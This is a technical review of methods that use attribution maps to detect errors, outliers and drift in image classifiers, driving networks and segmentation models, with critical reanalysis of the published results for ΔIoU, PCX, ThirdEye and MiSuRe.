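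Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers often wrongly treat these two problems as the same. In their example, a classifier has learned to distinguish apes from bears. A house number is clearly outside its training data, and so is a meerkat, although it is closer. An ape of an unfamiliar breed is harder to place, and the classifier may well get it right. A detector trained to find outliers gets credit for flagging this correct prediction and for passing an ordinary photograph of a bear that the classifier has mistaken for an ape.

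Their results show the harm this can do. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods they tested, was then among the best for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it did better than softmax confidence when the new images came from unknown classes in a different collection, with an AURC of 0.185 against 0.208 (lower is better). On a different dataset, with images of unfamiliar varieties of known classes, it did worse, with 0.159 against 0.105. A clinic that mostly photographs moles with new cameras or on new patients would benefit more from a score that works on unfamiliar varieties of known classes.

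Evidence that GAIA detects unfamiliar inputs therefore would not show that it detects errors. GAIA could also miss the coloured patch. If a model has learned to associate patches with benign lesions, a map that highlights a patch is normal, because the maps of many correctly classified benign images highlight patches too. Methods that compare a map with the typical maps for its class have the same problem when the spurious feature is common enough in that class.

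### Overlap between two maps

The fourth score, ΔIoU, directly addresses ordinary errors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, studied classifiers that inspect industrial parts for surface defects. Each image is either "defect" or "background", meaning the part is clean. The dangerous error is a missed defect, so ΔIoU applies only to images the classifier has labeled clean.

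ΔIoU compares three maps of the same image. Two are Grad-CAM maps, one for the defect class and one for the background class. The third comes from FullGrad, which adds up gradient times input and the corresponding product for the bias terms in every layer:

$$M = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x} \odot x + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} \Psi\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b^{kl}} \odot b^{kl}\Big),$$

where $b^{kl}$ is the bias of channel $k$ in layer $l$ and $\Psi$ stands for processing steps that make the parts comparable. In the examples that Dong and colleagues show, the two Grad-CAM maps highlight complementary areas, while FullGrad gives almost the same map for both classes. They believe that FullGrad picks out anything that isn't background, whichever class it supports, because it includes early layers that have not yet learned to separate the classes.

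The procedure turns each map into a black-and-white mask, using a threshold that adapts to the map's own values. It then measures how much two masks overlap by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). The score is

$$\Delta\text{IoU} = \text{IoU}(E_{\text{defect}}, E_{\text{FullGrad}}) - \text{IoU}(E_{\text{background}}, E_{\text{FullGrad}}).$$

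Suppose the classifier has missed a scratch. FullGrad highlights 20 cells around it, the defect map highlights 25, and they share 15, so their IoU is 15/30, or 0.5. The background map highlights 100 cells and shares 5 with FullGrad, for an IoU of 5/115, or about 0.04. The score is 0.5 − 0.04, or 0.46. On a clean part, FullGrad's map should mostly overlap the background map, which makes the score low or negative. Dong and colleagues flag an image when the score exceeds 0.2.

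The defect and background maps may be complementary because the network has only two classes. Only the difference between the two logits affects the probabilities, and training pushes the logits in opposite directions. If one logit ends up as the negative of the other, the Grad-CAM weights for one class are also the negatives of those for the other. The ReLU then keeps the positive part of the weighted sum for the defect map and the negative part for the background map, so the two can't overlap. In that case, ΔIoU measures whether the area that FullGrad highlights contains evidence for or against a defect. It doesn't measure how strong that evidence is, because the adaptive threshold can turn even a very faint map into a mask.

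The first dataset, Kolektor SDD, was too small to show much. Of the 106 images that the classifier labeled clean, only one had a defect. ΔIoU flagged 22 images, including the defective one. The comparison method, which flagged images with a softmax confidence below 0.95, flagged two and missed the defective one.

Kolektor SDD2 is more informative. Here the test set contained 894 clean images and 110 with defects. A VGG16 network called 906 images clean, 19 of them wrongly. ΔIoU caught 10 of the 19 missed defects and the confidence threshold caught 2, from which Dong and colleagues conclude that their method identifies risks that confidence does not. But their counts also show how many images each method flagged:

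| Network and flag | Images flagged | Missed defects caught | Share of flags that were right | Expected from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 | 15 of 906 | 2 of 19 | 13.3% | 0.3 |
| VGG16, ΔIoU | 74 of 906 | 10 of 19 | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| VGG16, ΔIoU with enhancement | 485 of 906 | 17 of 19 | 3.5% | 10.2 |
| VGG16 with attention, ΔIoU | 128 of 895 | 10 of 14 | 7.8% | 2.0 |
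| VGG16 with attention, ΔIoU with enhancement | 645 of 895 | 14 of 14 | 2.2% | 10.1 |

ΔIoU caught five times as many missed defects as the confidence threshold, but it also flagged five times as many images. With either method, about one flagged image in seven contained a missed defect. Both do much better than random flagging, so ΔIoU does carry information about errors, but the comparison does not show that it is more informative than softmax confidence.

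If confidence also flagged 74 images, it would need to find 8 more missed defects among the additional 59 to match ΔIoU. The data reported for one threshold don't show whether it would. A sample of 15 flags, 2 of them correct, is too small to extrapolate from, since the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 40%.

The threshold of 0.95 is also arbitrary. With two classes, a confidence below 0.95 in "clean" is the same as a probability above 0.05 for "defect", so this flag lowers the level at which the classifier reports a possible defect. Dong and colleagues could have lowered it further, to 0.01 or 0.001, until it flagged 74 images. Seventeen of the 19 missed defects had a confidence of at least 0.95, but so did 874 of the 887 images correctly called clean, so the result would depend on how confidence ranks the images within this group. Rounding distorts the ranking most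 in this group, so the comparison should use 64-bit precision or the difference between the logits.

Dong and colleagues report that ΔIoU raised recall, the share of defective parts that the system finds, from 82.7% to 91.0%. The higher figure should also be read with care because it excludes the flagged images. The network found 91 of the 100 remaining defects, but this was no more than it found before, so the improvement depends on an inspector recognising the ten defects in the flagged images.

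To catch the remaining defects, Dong and colleagues added a step they call adversarial enhancement. Before computing the maps, they changed the image slightly in the direction that raises the defect logit, taking two steps of size 0.01 with the same kind of gradient an attacker would use. This should make the traces of a missed defect easier for the network to detect, but the procedure can't distinguish images with a missed defect from clean ones, so it pushes clean images towards "defect" as well.

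The last row of the table shows the result for a version of VGG16 with an attention module, which learns to emphasise certain channels and image areas. The enhanced score flagged 645 of the 895 images that the network had classified as clean, including all 14 missed defects, and Dong and colleagues report a recall of 100%. Flagging that many images at random would include about 10 of the 14 defects on average, and all of them about once in a hundred attempts. The score is probably better than chance, but an inspector would have to look at 72% of the parts that the network had passed, and a factory with the capacity to do that might prefer to inspect every part.

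Dong and colleagues acknowledge the high number of false alarms and found that many of the wrongly flagged parts look defective. This suggests that ΔIoU acts partly as a second, more sensitive defect detector. That could still be useful, particularly if it finds defects that a lower confidence threshold would miss. At least 8 of the 10 defects it caught without enhancement had a softmax confidence of 0.95 or more.

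The natural next test is to use both flags together. On the original VGG16 network, an inspector who checked every image flagged by either method would review between 74 and 89 images and find between 10 and 12 of the 19 missed defects, depending on how much the flags overlap. To test whether the maps are worth computing, a researcher could combine ΔIoU and softmax confidence with a weight tuned on separate validation images, as Shin and Kim did for CANARY. The researcher could then compare how many missed defects the combination and softmax confidence alone catch when each flags 74 images.

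## Comparing a prediction's reasons with those usual for its class

ΔIoU compares several maps of one image, so it can't show whether the model reached its prediction the way it usually does for that class. If a classifier usually recognises flamingos by their red feathers, an operator might want to know when it relies mainly on the surrounding water instead, even though the prediction may well be right.

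Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, automate this comparison with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). PCX uses vectors of concept relevances, with one number per channel, instead of attribution maps.

### How PCX works

In a preparation step done only once, PCX runs the training images of a class through the network and uses LRP's ε-rule to compute each image's concept relevances. It divides each image's relevance vector by the sum of its absolute values, so that the entries are shares of the total. The vector (0.5, 2.0) from the two-feature model becomes (0.2, 0.8).

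PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class $k$. This describes them as a few bell-shaped clouds:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

Here $\nu$ is a relevance vector, $\mu_i^k$ is the centre of cloud $i$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes the cloud's width and shape, and $\lambda_i^k$ is the cloud's share of the class. Each centre is a prototype, meaning a typical combination of reasons for predicting that class. A class can have several prototypes. For example, a classifier may use different concepts for eagles in flight and for close-ups of their heads. A centre is an average and need not match any real image, so PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image.

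For a new prediction, PCX computes the relevance vector $\nu$ and its log-likelihood under the mixture of the predicted class, $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$. A low value means that the combination of reasons is unusual for that class. The difference from the nearest prototype, $\Delta = \nu - \mu_i^k$, shows which concepts are overused (positive entries) and which are underused (negative entries). In the flamingo example of Dreyer and colleagues, "water" is overused, "red color" is underused, and the likelihood is slightly below the ordinary range.

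The covariance matrix matters because some concepts normally rise and fall together. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. If both are one standard deviation above their means, the squared distance from the prototype, adjusted for the covariance, is 1.1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, it is 10. The density is about 85 times lower in the second case, although each concept is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases.

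PCX works on an existing network without changing it. In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) instead train a second network that classifies each image by its similarity to selected training images. They treat an image as an outlier when these similarities are low. This makes the similarities part of the prediction, but the operator has to train and deploy a new model.

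### Why relevances and not activations

Older detectors fit Gaussians to activations, which show what is present in a picture. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances work better, using seven families of ImageNet animals, such as terriers, snakes and cats. For each family, they modelled eight classes and measured how well the likelihood separated new images of those classes from images of five others in the family. LRP relevances reached an AUROC of 0.709 on VGG16, 0.788 on ResNet-18 and 0.828 on EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers. Activations reached only 0.543 to 0.608, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

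The networks had learned all thirteen classes in each of these tests, so the result shows that relevance vectors differ between related classes, not that PCX recognises animals the network has never seen. Part of the advantage may also come from how the scores are computed. Relevances start from the logit of one class, and different classes' logits have different derivatives even for the same image, so a relevance vector may reflect the class being explained as well as the image's content.

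The choice of attribution method also mattered. Gradient times input was nearly as good as LRP on VGG16 and ResNet-18, but reached only 0.729 on EfficientNet-B0. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the channels ranked highest in the prototypes, the logit fell somewhat more for LRP than for activations on all three networks, so LRP relevances also appear slightly more faithful.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

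The next test gave classifiers trained on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, photographs of rooms, places, textures and objects other than birds. For comparison, Dreyer and colleagues included softmax confidence and the Energy score. The Energy score is computed from all the logits and keeps their overall size, which softmax discards. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three networks and four sets of unfamiliar images. The last column replaces the likelihood with the plain distance to the prototype, which needs no covariance matrix.

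| Training data | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | PCX, likelihood | PCX, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.920 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.872 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet | 0.959 | 0.996 | 0.843 | 0.991 | 0.988 |

PCX beats softmax confidence on all three datasets, but the Energy score does slightly better than PCX on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Energy score's poor average on birds comes mostly from EfficientNet-B0, where it fell to 0.477 on photographs of rooms. On the other two networks it averaged 0.957, against 0.985 for PCX. The Energy score needs only the logits, so an operator who just wants to detect unfamiliar images could try it first.

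None of these experiments measures whether predictions with a low likelihood are more often wrong. The four unusual predictions that Dreyer and colleagues examine in detail are all correct: an ostrich behind a fence, a cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, a stuffed eagle hanging in a room, and a blurred ambulance. Flagging them as likely errors would produce false alarms. They could still help find weaknesses in the model, since the fence contributed strongly to the "ostrich" prediction and blur to the "ambulance" prediction.

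### When the usual reason is wrong

Like GAIA, PCX can miss a spurious feature that is common in the predicted class. Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. Dreyer and colleagues found that the watermark was the most characteristic concept of the class prototype. If a VGG16 network classified a new picture as a carton because of its watermark, PCX would therefore not flag the picture.

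The "carton" class also contains many pictures of cats sitting in cartons, and the network used cat features as evidence for the class. With one prototype, the predictions for these pictures form a cluster of low-likelihood outliers, even though their softmax confidence is high. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes, one prototype represented the cat pictures. The same prediction can therefore look suspicious or normal depending on how many prototypes the operator chooses.

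The coloured patches in the skin-lesion data are probably common enough to get a prototype too. In the two-feature model, benign images without a patch have relevances of (1, 0), and benign images with a patch have (0.2, 0.8). Two prototypes would lie at these two points. A malignant lesion beside a patch, with *lesion* at 0 and *marker* at 1, gets the label "benign" and relevances of (0, 1). This is close to the second prototype, so PCX might well treat the wrong prediction as ordinary.

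To remedy this, a person can inspect each prototype's nearest training images and strongest concepts before deployment, and mark the prototypes that rely on something invalid. PCX can then assign each new prediction to its nearest prototype and issue a warning if that prototype is marked. Dreyer and colleagues suggest such a warning for the class "buckeye", where one prototype shows whole trees without the nut. They did not measure how many errors these warnings would catch. Correct predictions would also trigger warnings, since most lesions beside a coloured patch in the ISIC collection are benign.

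Inspection can also explain why PCX misses an unfamiliar image. PCX accepted one blurry photograph of a room as a normal "Windsor tie" because a "blur" concept was important both for the photograph and for a prototype of the class. Many training pictures of Windsor ties are low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

### Bad training data

Looking through the prototypes turned up a number of problems in ImageNet itself. The collection comes from keyword searches, and ambiguous names brought in the wrong objects:

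- The class "lacewing", an insect, contains Leopard Lacewing butterflies.
- "Tiger cat" contains tigers.
- "Passenger car", which means a railway carriage, contains cars and buses.
- "Lynx" contains Blue Lynx Ragdolls, a kind of domestic cat.

Each of these groups formed a prototype because the network used different concepts for the wrong objects than for the right ones. Tigers were so common among the "tiger cats" that the prototype nearest to the cat on the jaguar blanket was a tiger. Other prototypes showed white wolves behind fences and dogs with tennis balls. SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, uses a similar idea.

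The classes "Windsor tie", "milk can" and "red-breasted merganser" all had prototypes for blurred pictures. The network had learned to recognise the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, from uniforms, because random cropping during the preparation of the training data had cut off some of the soldiers' heads and helmets.

People found these examples by looking, and Dreyer and colleagues do not report what share of all mislabeled images their method finds. A mistake has to be fairly common to form a prototype. A single mislabeled tiger might show up as an outlier, but so would an unusual photograph of a real tiger cat.

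### What the comparison requires

Computing the likelihood requires enough images to estimate a covariance matrix. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species, while the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels. Thirty images are too few to determine the 131,328 separate entries of a full covariance matrix, and the matrix can't be inverted unless the software stabilises it, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes unstable with few images. PCX still did very well on CUB-200, perhaps because rooms and textures are so different from birds that a rough estimate is enough. A rare skin disease with 30 images would be a harder test if the unusual cases looked much like the normal ones.

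Plain distance avoids the covariance matrix. It lowered the AUROC by only 0.009 on CUB-200 but by 0.063 on CIFAR-10. Adding prototypes improves outlier detection, but it leaves fewer images for each prototype and makes the prototypes less stable when the training images change.

A person also needs time to view the prototypes. With eight prototypes per class and six pictures per prototype, she would have to view 96 pictures for a classifier of benign and malignant lesions, and 48,000 for a classifier covering all of ImageNet. She would have to repeat the work after the network is retrained, because its channels may then stand for different concepts.

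### Failure warnings in driving networks

A car's camera produces a stream of images, so a monitor can also compare an attribution map with the maps from the preceding seconds. Networks that predict a steering angle have no softmax confidence, so other warning signals could help. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), an early attempt, trained a second network to predict the steering error, and this network did better with attribution maps as input than with camera images. Training it requires examples of errors, which are hard to collect in advance for every situation.

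ThirdEye, by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), needs only examples of normal driving. For each camera image, it adds noise to 20 copies, computes the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixels of each copy, and averages the results into one map. It then reduces the map to a number in one of three ways:

- the average brightness of the map;
- the average change since the previous map, on the theory that an unsure network shifts its focus often;
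- the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and restores it, and that has practised only on maps from normal driving.

ThirdEye takes the highest value in each window of about one second. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the values from normal driving and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. By design, 5% of normal windows should then trigger a false alarm, or about three per minute, which few drivers would tolerate.

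Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator on a single steering network, DAVE-2. They collected 349 failures, in which the car left the road. Some came from darkness, rain, snow or fog that was missing from the network's training data, and about two thirds came from versions of the network with deliberate faults, such as wrong training labels. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image itself. In its original test, reported in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving.

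The main measure was $F_3$, which combines precision, the share of warnings that are right, with recall, the share of failures that the monitor predicts:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{9 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

$F_3$ penalizes false alarms only lightly, so a monitor that catches every failure still scores 71 out of 100 when four fifths of its warnings are wrong. When ThirdEye used the change between maps as its score, it predicted 99% of failures in the three seconds before they happened, with a precision of 44%. Its $F_3$ was 85, compared with 57 for SelfOracle.

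The gap may be smaller than that. For severe weather and darkness, Stocco and colleagues list a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% for SelfOracle. Those figures would give an $F_3$ of about 68, but they list 33. Averaging over several conditions can produce a difference, though rarely one this large. With 68 in place of 33, SelfOracle's overall score would be about 69, still well below ThirdEye's.

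Two members of the group later took part in a new comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). It used the same three benchmarks but adjusted the windows to the actual frame rate and gave each monitor its best threshold. It also added two measures of uncertainty. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random weights, and the monitor warns when their steering angles disagree. MC dropout runs one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. The columns for the three benchmarks and their average give $F_3$ scores.

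| Monitor | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60% | 79% |
| MC dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96% | 94% |

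ThirdEye is now last on average, and only a quarter of its warnings are correct. It still beats SelfOracle on faulty networks, which makes sense because a faulty network can drive off the road in ordinary sunshine, when the camera images look normal. The ensembles also beat ThirdEye on faulty networks, which is a little surprising. Their members are separately trained networks without faults, so their disagreement presumably reflects how unusual the scene was rather than the faulty network's uncertainty.

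Grewal and colleagues found that ensembles, which measure uncertainty, ran much faster than ThirdEye, whereas Stocco and colleagues had argued in 2022 that uncertainty measures were generally too slow for use on the road. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the ensembles. Even if that figure refers to the fastest ensemble, ThirdEye would process fewer than four images per second. All these results come from one small steering network in one simulator, where attribution maps were less accurate and slower than a simpler method.

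### Watching many predictions at once

An operator can also look for gradual changes over weeks, known as data drift, which might come from a new camera or a different group of patients. A signal too weak to flag single images may be strong enough to detect drift. Suppose a new camera lowers PCX's log-likelihoods by a fifth of their standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, the AUROC for telling a new image from an old one is only 0.56. But the average over 1,000 independent images has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the shift would be about six times that error.

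Prototypes would make such a change easier to interpret. If the share of "benign" predictions nearest to the coloured-patch prototype rose from 10% to 18%, the clinic would know to ask whether someone had started using more patches. Dreyer and colleagues mention tracking prototypes during training as a possible way to detect drift, but they did not test it. A test would have to compare the relevances with signals that are easier to compute, such as average brightness or softmax confidence, because averaging reveals small shifts in those too.

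Some harmful changes would barely change the distribution of relevances. If nurses began placing the patches beside malignant lesions instead of benign ones, the number of predictions that relied on patches could stay the same while many more of them became wrong. Detecting this would require a sample of confirmed diagnoses.

Existing software for this kind of monitoring does not necessarily look for drift in explanations. *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI* (Chung and Binda, 2025) describes a tool that stores every image with its prediction and attribution maps and shows them on a dashboard. The tool detects outliers from the images themselves. It either fits a Gaussian mixture to simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of the pixels, or checks how well a few principal components reconstruct the image's embedding, a list of numbers from a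 general-purpose vision-language model. The attribution maps are for the person who opens a flagged case. The explanations in a driving monitor by Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) likewise refer to outside conditions such as weather and time of day, not to attributions.

Chung and Binda demonstrate Obz AI on everyday photographs and on scans of lung nodules, but they do not report detection rates or false alarms for either, so their paper does not show that the tool's warnings are reliable. An engineer could download the stored maps and check them for drift. Because these maps score pixels rather than channels, she would have to compute the concept relevances for PCX separately.

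## Attribution for segmentation models

Most of the methods so far explain a single number, such as the logit of the predicted class or a steering angle. A segmentation model computes a logit for every class at every pixel, which gives five million logits for 20 classes and an image of 500 by 500 pixels. Anyone who wants an attribution map therefore has to choose a target, which is the logit or sum of logits to explain.

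### How the target changes the map

Take a strip of five pixels with brightness 2, 1, 2, 2 and 0. The first belongs to a sticker, the next three to a lesion with a faint left edge, and the last to bare skin. A very simple segmenter adds each pixel's brightness to that of its neighbours and subtracts 3.5. This gives logits of −0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. A logit above zero means "lesion", so the mask covers exactly the three lesion pixels. Gradient times input gives these maps for four different targets:

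| Target | Sticker | Faint edge | Lesion centre | Right edge | Skin | Sticker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Sum over the mask | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 14% |
| Both border pixels | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 22% |
| Left border pixel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

All four maps are correct, but the first gives little hint that removing the sticker would lower the logit at the faint edge from 1.5 to −0.5 and shrink the mask's area by a third. Summing over the mask dilutes the sticker's effect because most of the mask doesn't depend on it, and in a real lesion with thousands of pixels the sticker's share could be tiny. An operator who doubts the outline should therefore explain the border, or only the part of it that looks wrong.

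A target can also be too broad because it covers several objects. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) criticizes maps for a whole class on this ground, because a patient may have dozens of brain lesions and one map for all of them does not explain why the model marked any particular one.

### Seg-Grad-CAM

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM by replacing the class score with a sum of logits over a set of pixels $\mathcal{M}$:

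$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

The set can contain one pixel, one object or the whole image. They tried the method on street scenes with a U-Net, a segmentation model that compresses the image to a coarse grid (the bottleneck) and then expands it back to full size. When they explained the class "sky" over all pixels, the map highlighted a tree most strongly. That may be a sensible cue, since sky often begins where a tree ends, but they did not test whether the prediction depended on the tree.

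In Seg-Grad-CAM, the target affects only the channel weights $\alpha_k^c$. As in Grad-CAM, the map adds up the weighted channels at every position in the image. Vinogradova and colleagues note that a map for a single pixel can therefore highlight places too far away to influence that pixel. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also criticizes Seg-Grad-CAM for highlighting regions that did not contribute, a problem it inherits from Grad-CAM.

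Choosing a layer is also difficult. Vinogradova and colleagues preferred the bottleneck because maps from later layers look increasingly like the output mask. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits over the predicted polyp but uses the network's last layers, so a heatmap that closely matches the polyp may do little more than reproduce the mask.

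*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) tests the maps by blanking out everything outside the highlighted regions and running the segmenter again. It compares the new mask with the original using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In the strip above, the mask has three pixels with the sticker and two without it, and the two masks share two pixels, so their Dice score is 4/5, or 0.8.

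On abdominal CT scans, the regions from Seg-Grad-CAM were on average about 250 times as large as the organ, yet the U-Net reached a Dice of only 0.43 from these regions. With TransUNet, which contains a transformer, the score was 0.10. The paper that reports this comparison also proposes MiSuRe, which starts from the predicted object, grows the region until the segmenter reproduces its mask with a Dice of 0.9, and then prunes whatever it can. MiSuRe reached 0.80 on the U-Net with regions 11 times the size of the organ. It should score higher because it searches for a high Dice directly, but that doesn't explain why Seg-Grad-CAM did so poorly. On everyday photographs, MiSuRe needed only about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains, mostly along its outline.

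### Measuring reliance on context

A faithful attribution map for a segmentation model often resembles the predicted mask, so the operator learns little from it. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the map by channel. Its method, L-CRP, starts LRP with a relevance of 1 at every pixel the model assigned to the class and 0 elsewhere. It then lets relevance through only one channel of a chosen layer, so the map shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that channel. For an object detector, which draws a box around each object, L-CRP starts from the class logit of one box.

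The context score of channel $i$ is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{pq,i}(x_j)\,\bar m_{pq}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{pq,i}(x_j)},$$

where $a^+$ is the positive relevance at a position and $\bar m$ is 1 in the background and 0 on the object. A channel with 3 units of relevance on a frisbee and 1 unit on the dog beside it scores 0.25.

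To check these scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between context score and measured change was 0.55 for U-Net and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, both segmenters, and 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6, both detectors. For the U-Net, the context score is a rough guide, since it accounts for only 30% of the variation. Reading the relevances directly at the chosen layer, without tracing them back to the pixels, did almost as well on every network except YOLOv5. Activations gave only slightly lower correlations but greatly overestimated reliance on context. For example, a channel for giraffe skin responds to every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the bounding box.

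Changing the model's evidence is a stronger test than measuring the change in relevance, which comes from the same LRP computation as the context score. In YOLOv6, channels that respond to dogs contributed to detecting frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted a dog out of one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and made no significant difference in the others. The average effect is small, so the missed frisbee was probably a borderline detection.

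The detector's surfboard predictions depended on people more than its person predictions depended on surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person and only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so a person is strong evidence for a surfboard but not the reverse. For some pictures, switching off three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of context on a segmenter's predictions by altering the image. Their method keeps the object, blanks out everything around it, and searches for the smallest piece of context that restores the model's confidence inside the object. In one picture, a segmenter labelled a cow on a road as a horse. The method highlighted the context responsible, and the label changed to "cow" when the researchers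 removed that context.

Hoyer and colleagues also trained segmenters on digits that always appeared with a certain background texture. They report that gradient-based maps were too noisy to detect this bias reliably. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They didn't test LRP, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the L-CRP results.

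Reliance on context is often harmless. Hoyer and colleagues show a street scene in which the segmenter used a motorbike to recognise its rider, as a person would. The operator can therefore use a high context score to decide where to look, but she still has to judge whether the context is a valid reason.

### Predicting a bad mask from attributions

A predicted mask can be slightly or badly wrong, so a monitor for segmenters predicts how much the mask overlaps the true mask, or whether the overlap falls below some limit. Hasany and colleagues used three numbers from MiSuRe: how many times the region had to grow, how well the final region reproduced the mask, and how large it was compared with the object. A logistic regression used these numbers to predict whether the Dice score with the true mask would exceed 0.9. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 for the pancreas to 0.98 for the left kidney.

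They did not compare this with softmax confidence. They also found that smaller organs need relatively larger regions, so the classifier may partly measure organ size. Size is related to Dice because an error of a few pixels lowers the score more for a small organ than for a large one. The operator can measure size from the mask without computing attributions.

Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI*, tried to recognise false detections among the brain lesions that a U-Net had marked in patients with multiple sclerosis. For each lesion:

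1. They made 50 noisy copies of the scan and computed the gradient of every output point in the lesion with respect to the input.
2. At each input point, they kept the gradient with the largest absolute value and averaged over the copies.
3. They described the resulting map with 93 statistics of intensity and texture, and a logistic regression turned these into a probability that the lesion was real.

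In 37 test patients, this filter cut false detections from 1,818 to 763, but it also discarded 318 real lesions, raising missed lesions from 789 to 1,107. Of the 1,373 detections it removed, 77% were false, compared with 37% of all detections. The $F_1$ score, which weights precision and recall equally, rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

Spagnolo and colleagues report that adjusting the U-Net's output threshold did not improve $F_1$, so the attribution maps contain information that a single threshold doesn't capture. That information may not be specific to attribution, however. A fairer comparison would train the same logistic regression on the same 93 statistics, computed from the map of softmax probabilities or from the scan itself.

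### Monitors without attributions

Monitors based on softmax probabilities are a strong baseline for attribution-based ones. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) introduced MetaSeg, which measures how spread out the probabilities are within each predicted segment and uses a simple regression on these measurements to predict the segment's IoU. The predictions explained up to 84% of the variation in IoU.

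Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, measured what gradients add to MetaSeg. Their gradients show how strongly the last layer's weights would change if the model trained on its own prediction, so they are not attributions to the input. For a last layer that looks at one pixel at a time, their formula gives a score of

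$$\lVert (p_h)_{h \neq \hat c} \rVert \cdot \lVert \psi \rVert,$$

the size of the probabilities for all classes except the predicted class $\hat c$, times the size of the pixel's feature vector $\psi$. The first factor is already in the softmax output, and only the second is new. Adding these scores to MetaSeg improved the AUROC for recognising completely false segments by at most 1.02 percentage points and the explained variation in IoU by at most 3.98 points.

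*Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It measures how much a tumour mask changes when its context changes. This method is related to occlusion but produces no attribution map. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures, averaged over four combinations of training and test data. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes.

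| Signal | Networks needed | Mean AUROC | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 0.760 |
| Disagreement between altered copies of the scan | 1 | 0.863 | 0.790 |
| Disagreement between networks | 3 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Context sensitivity plus entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 0.826 |

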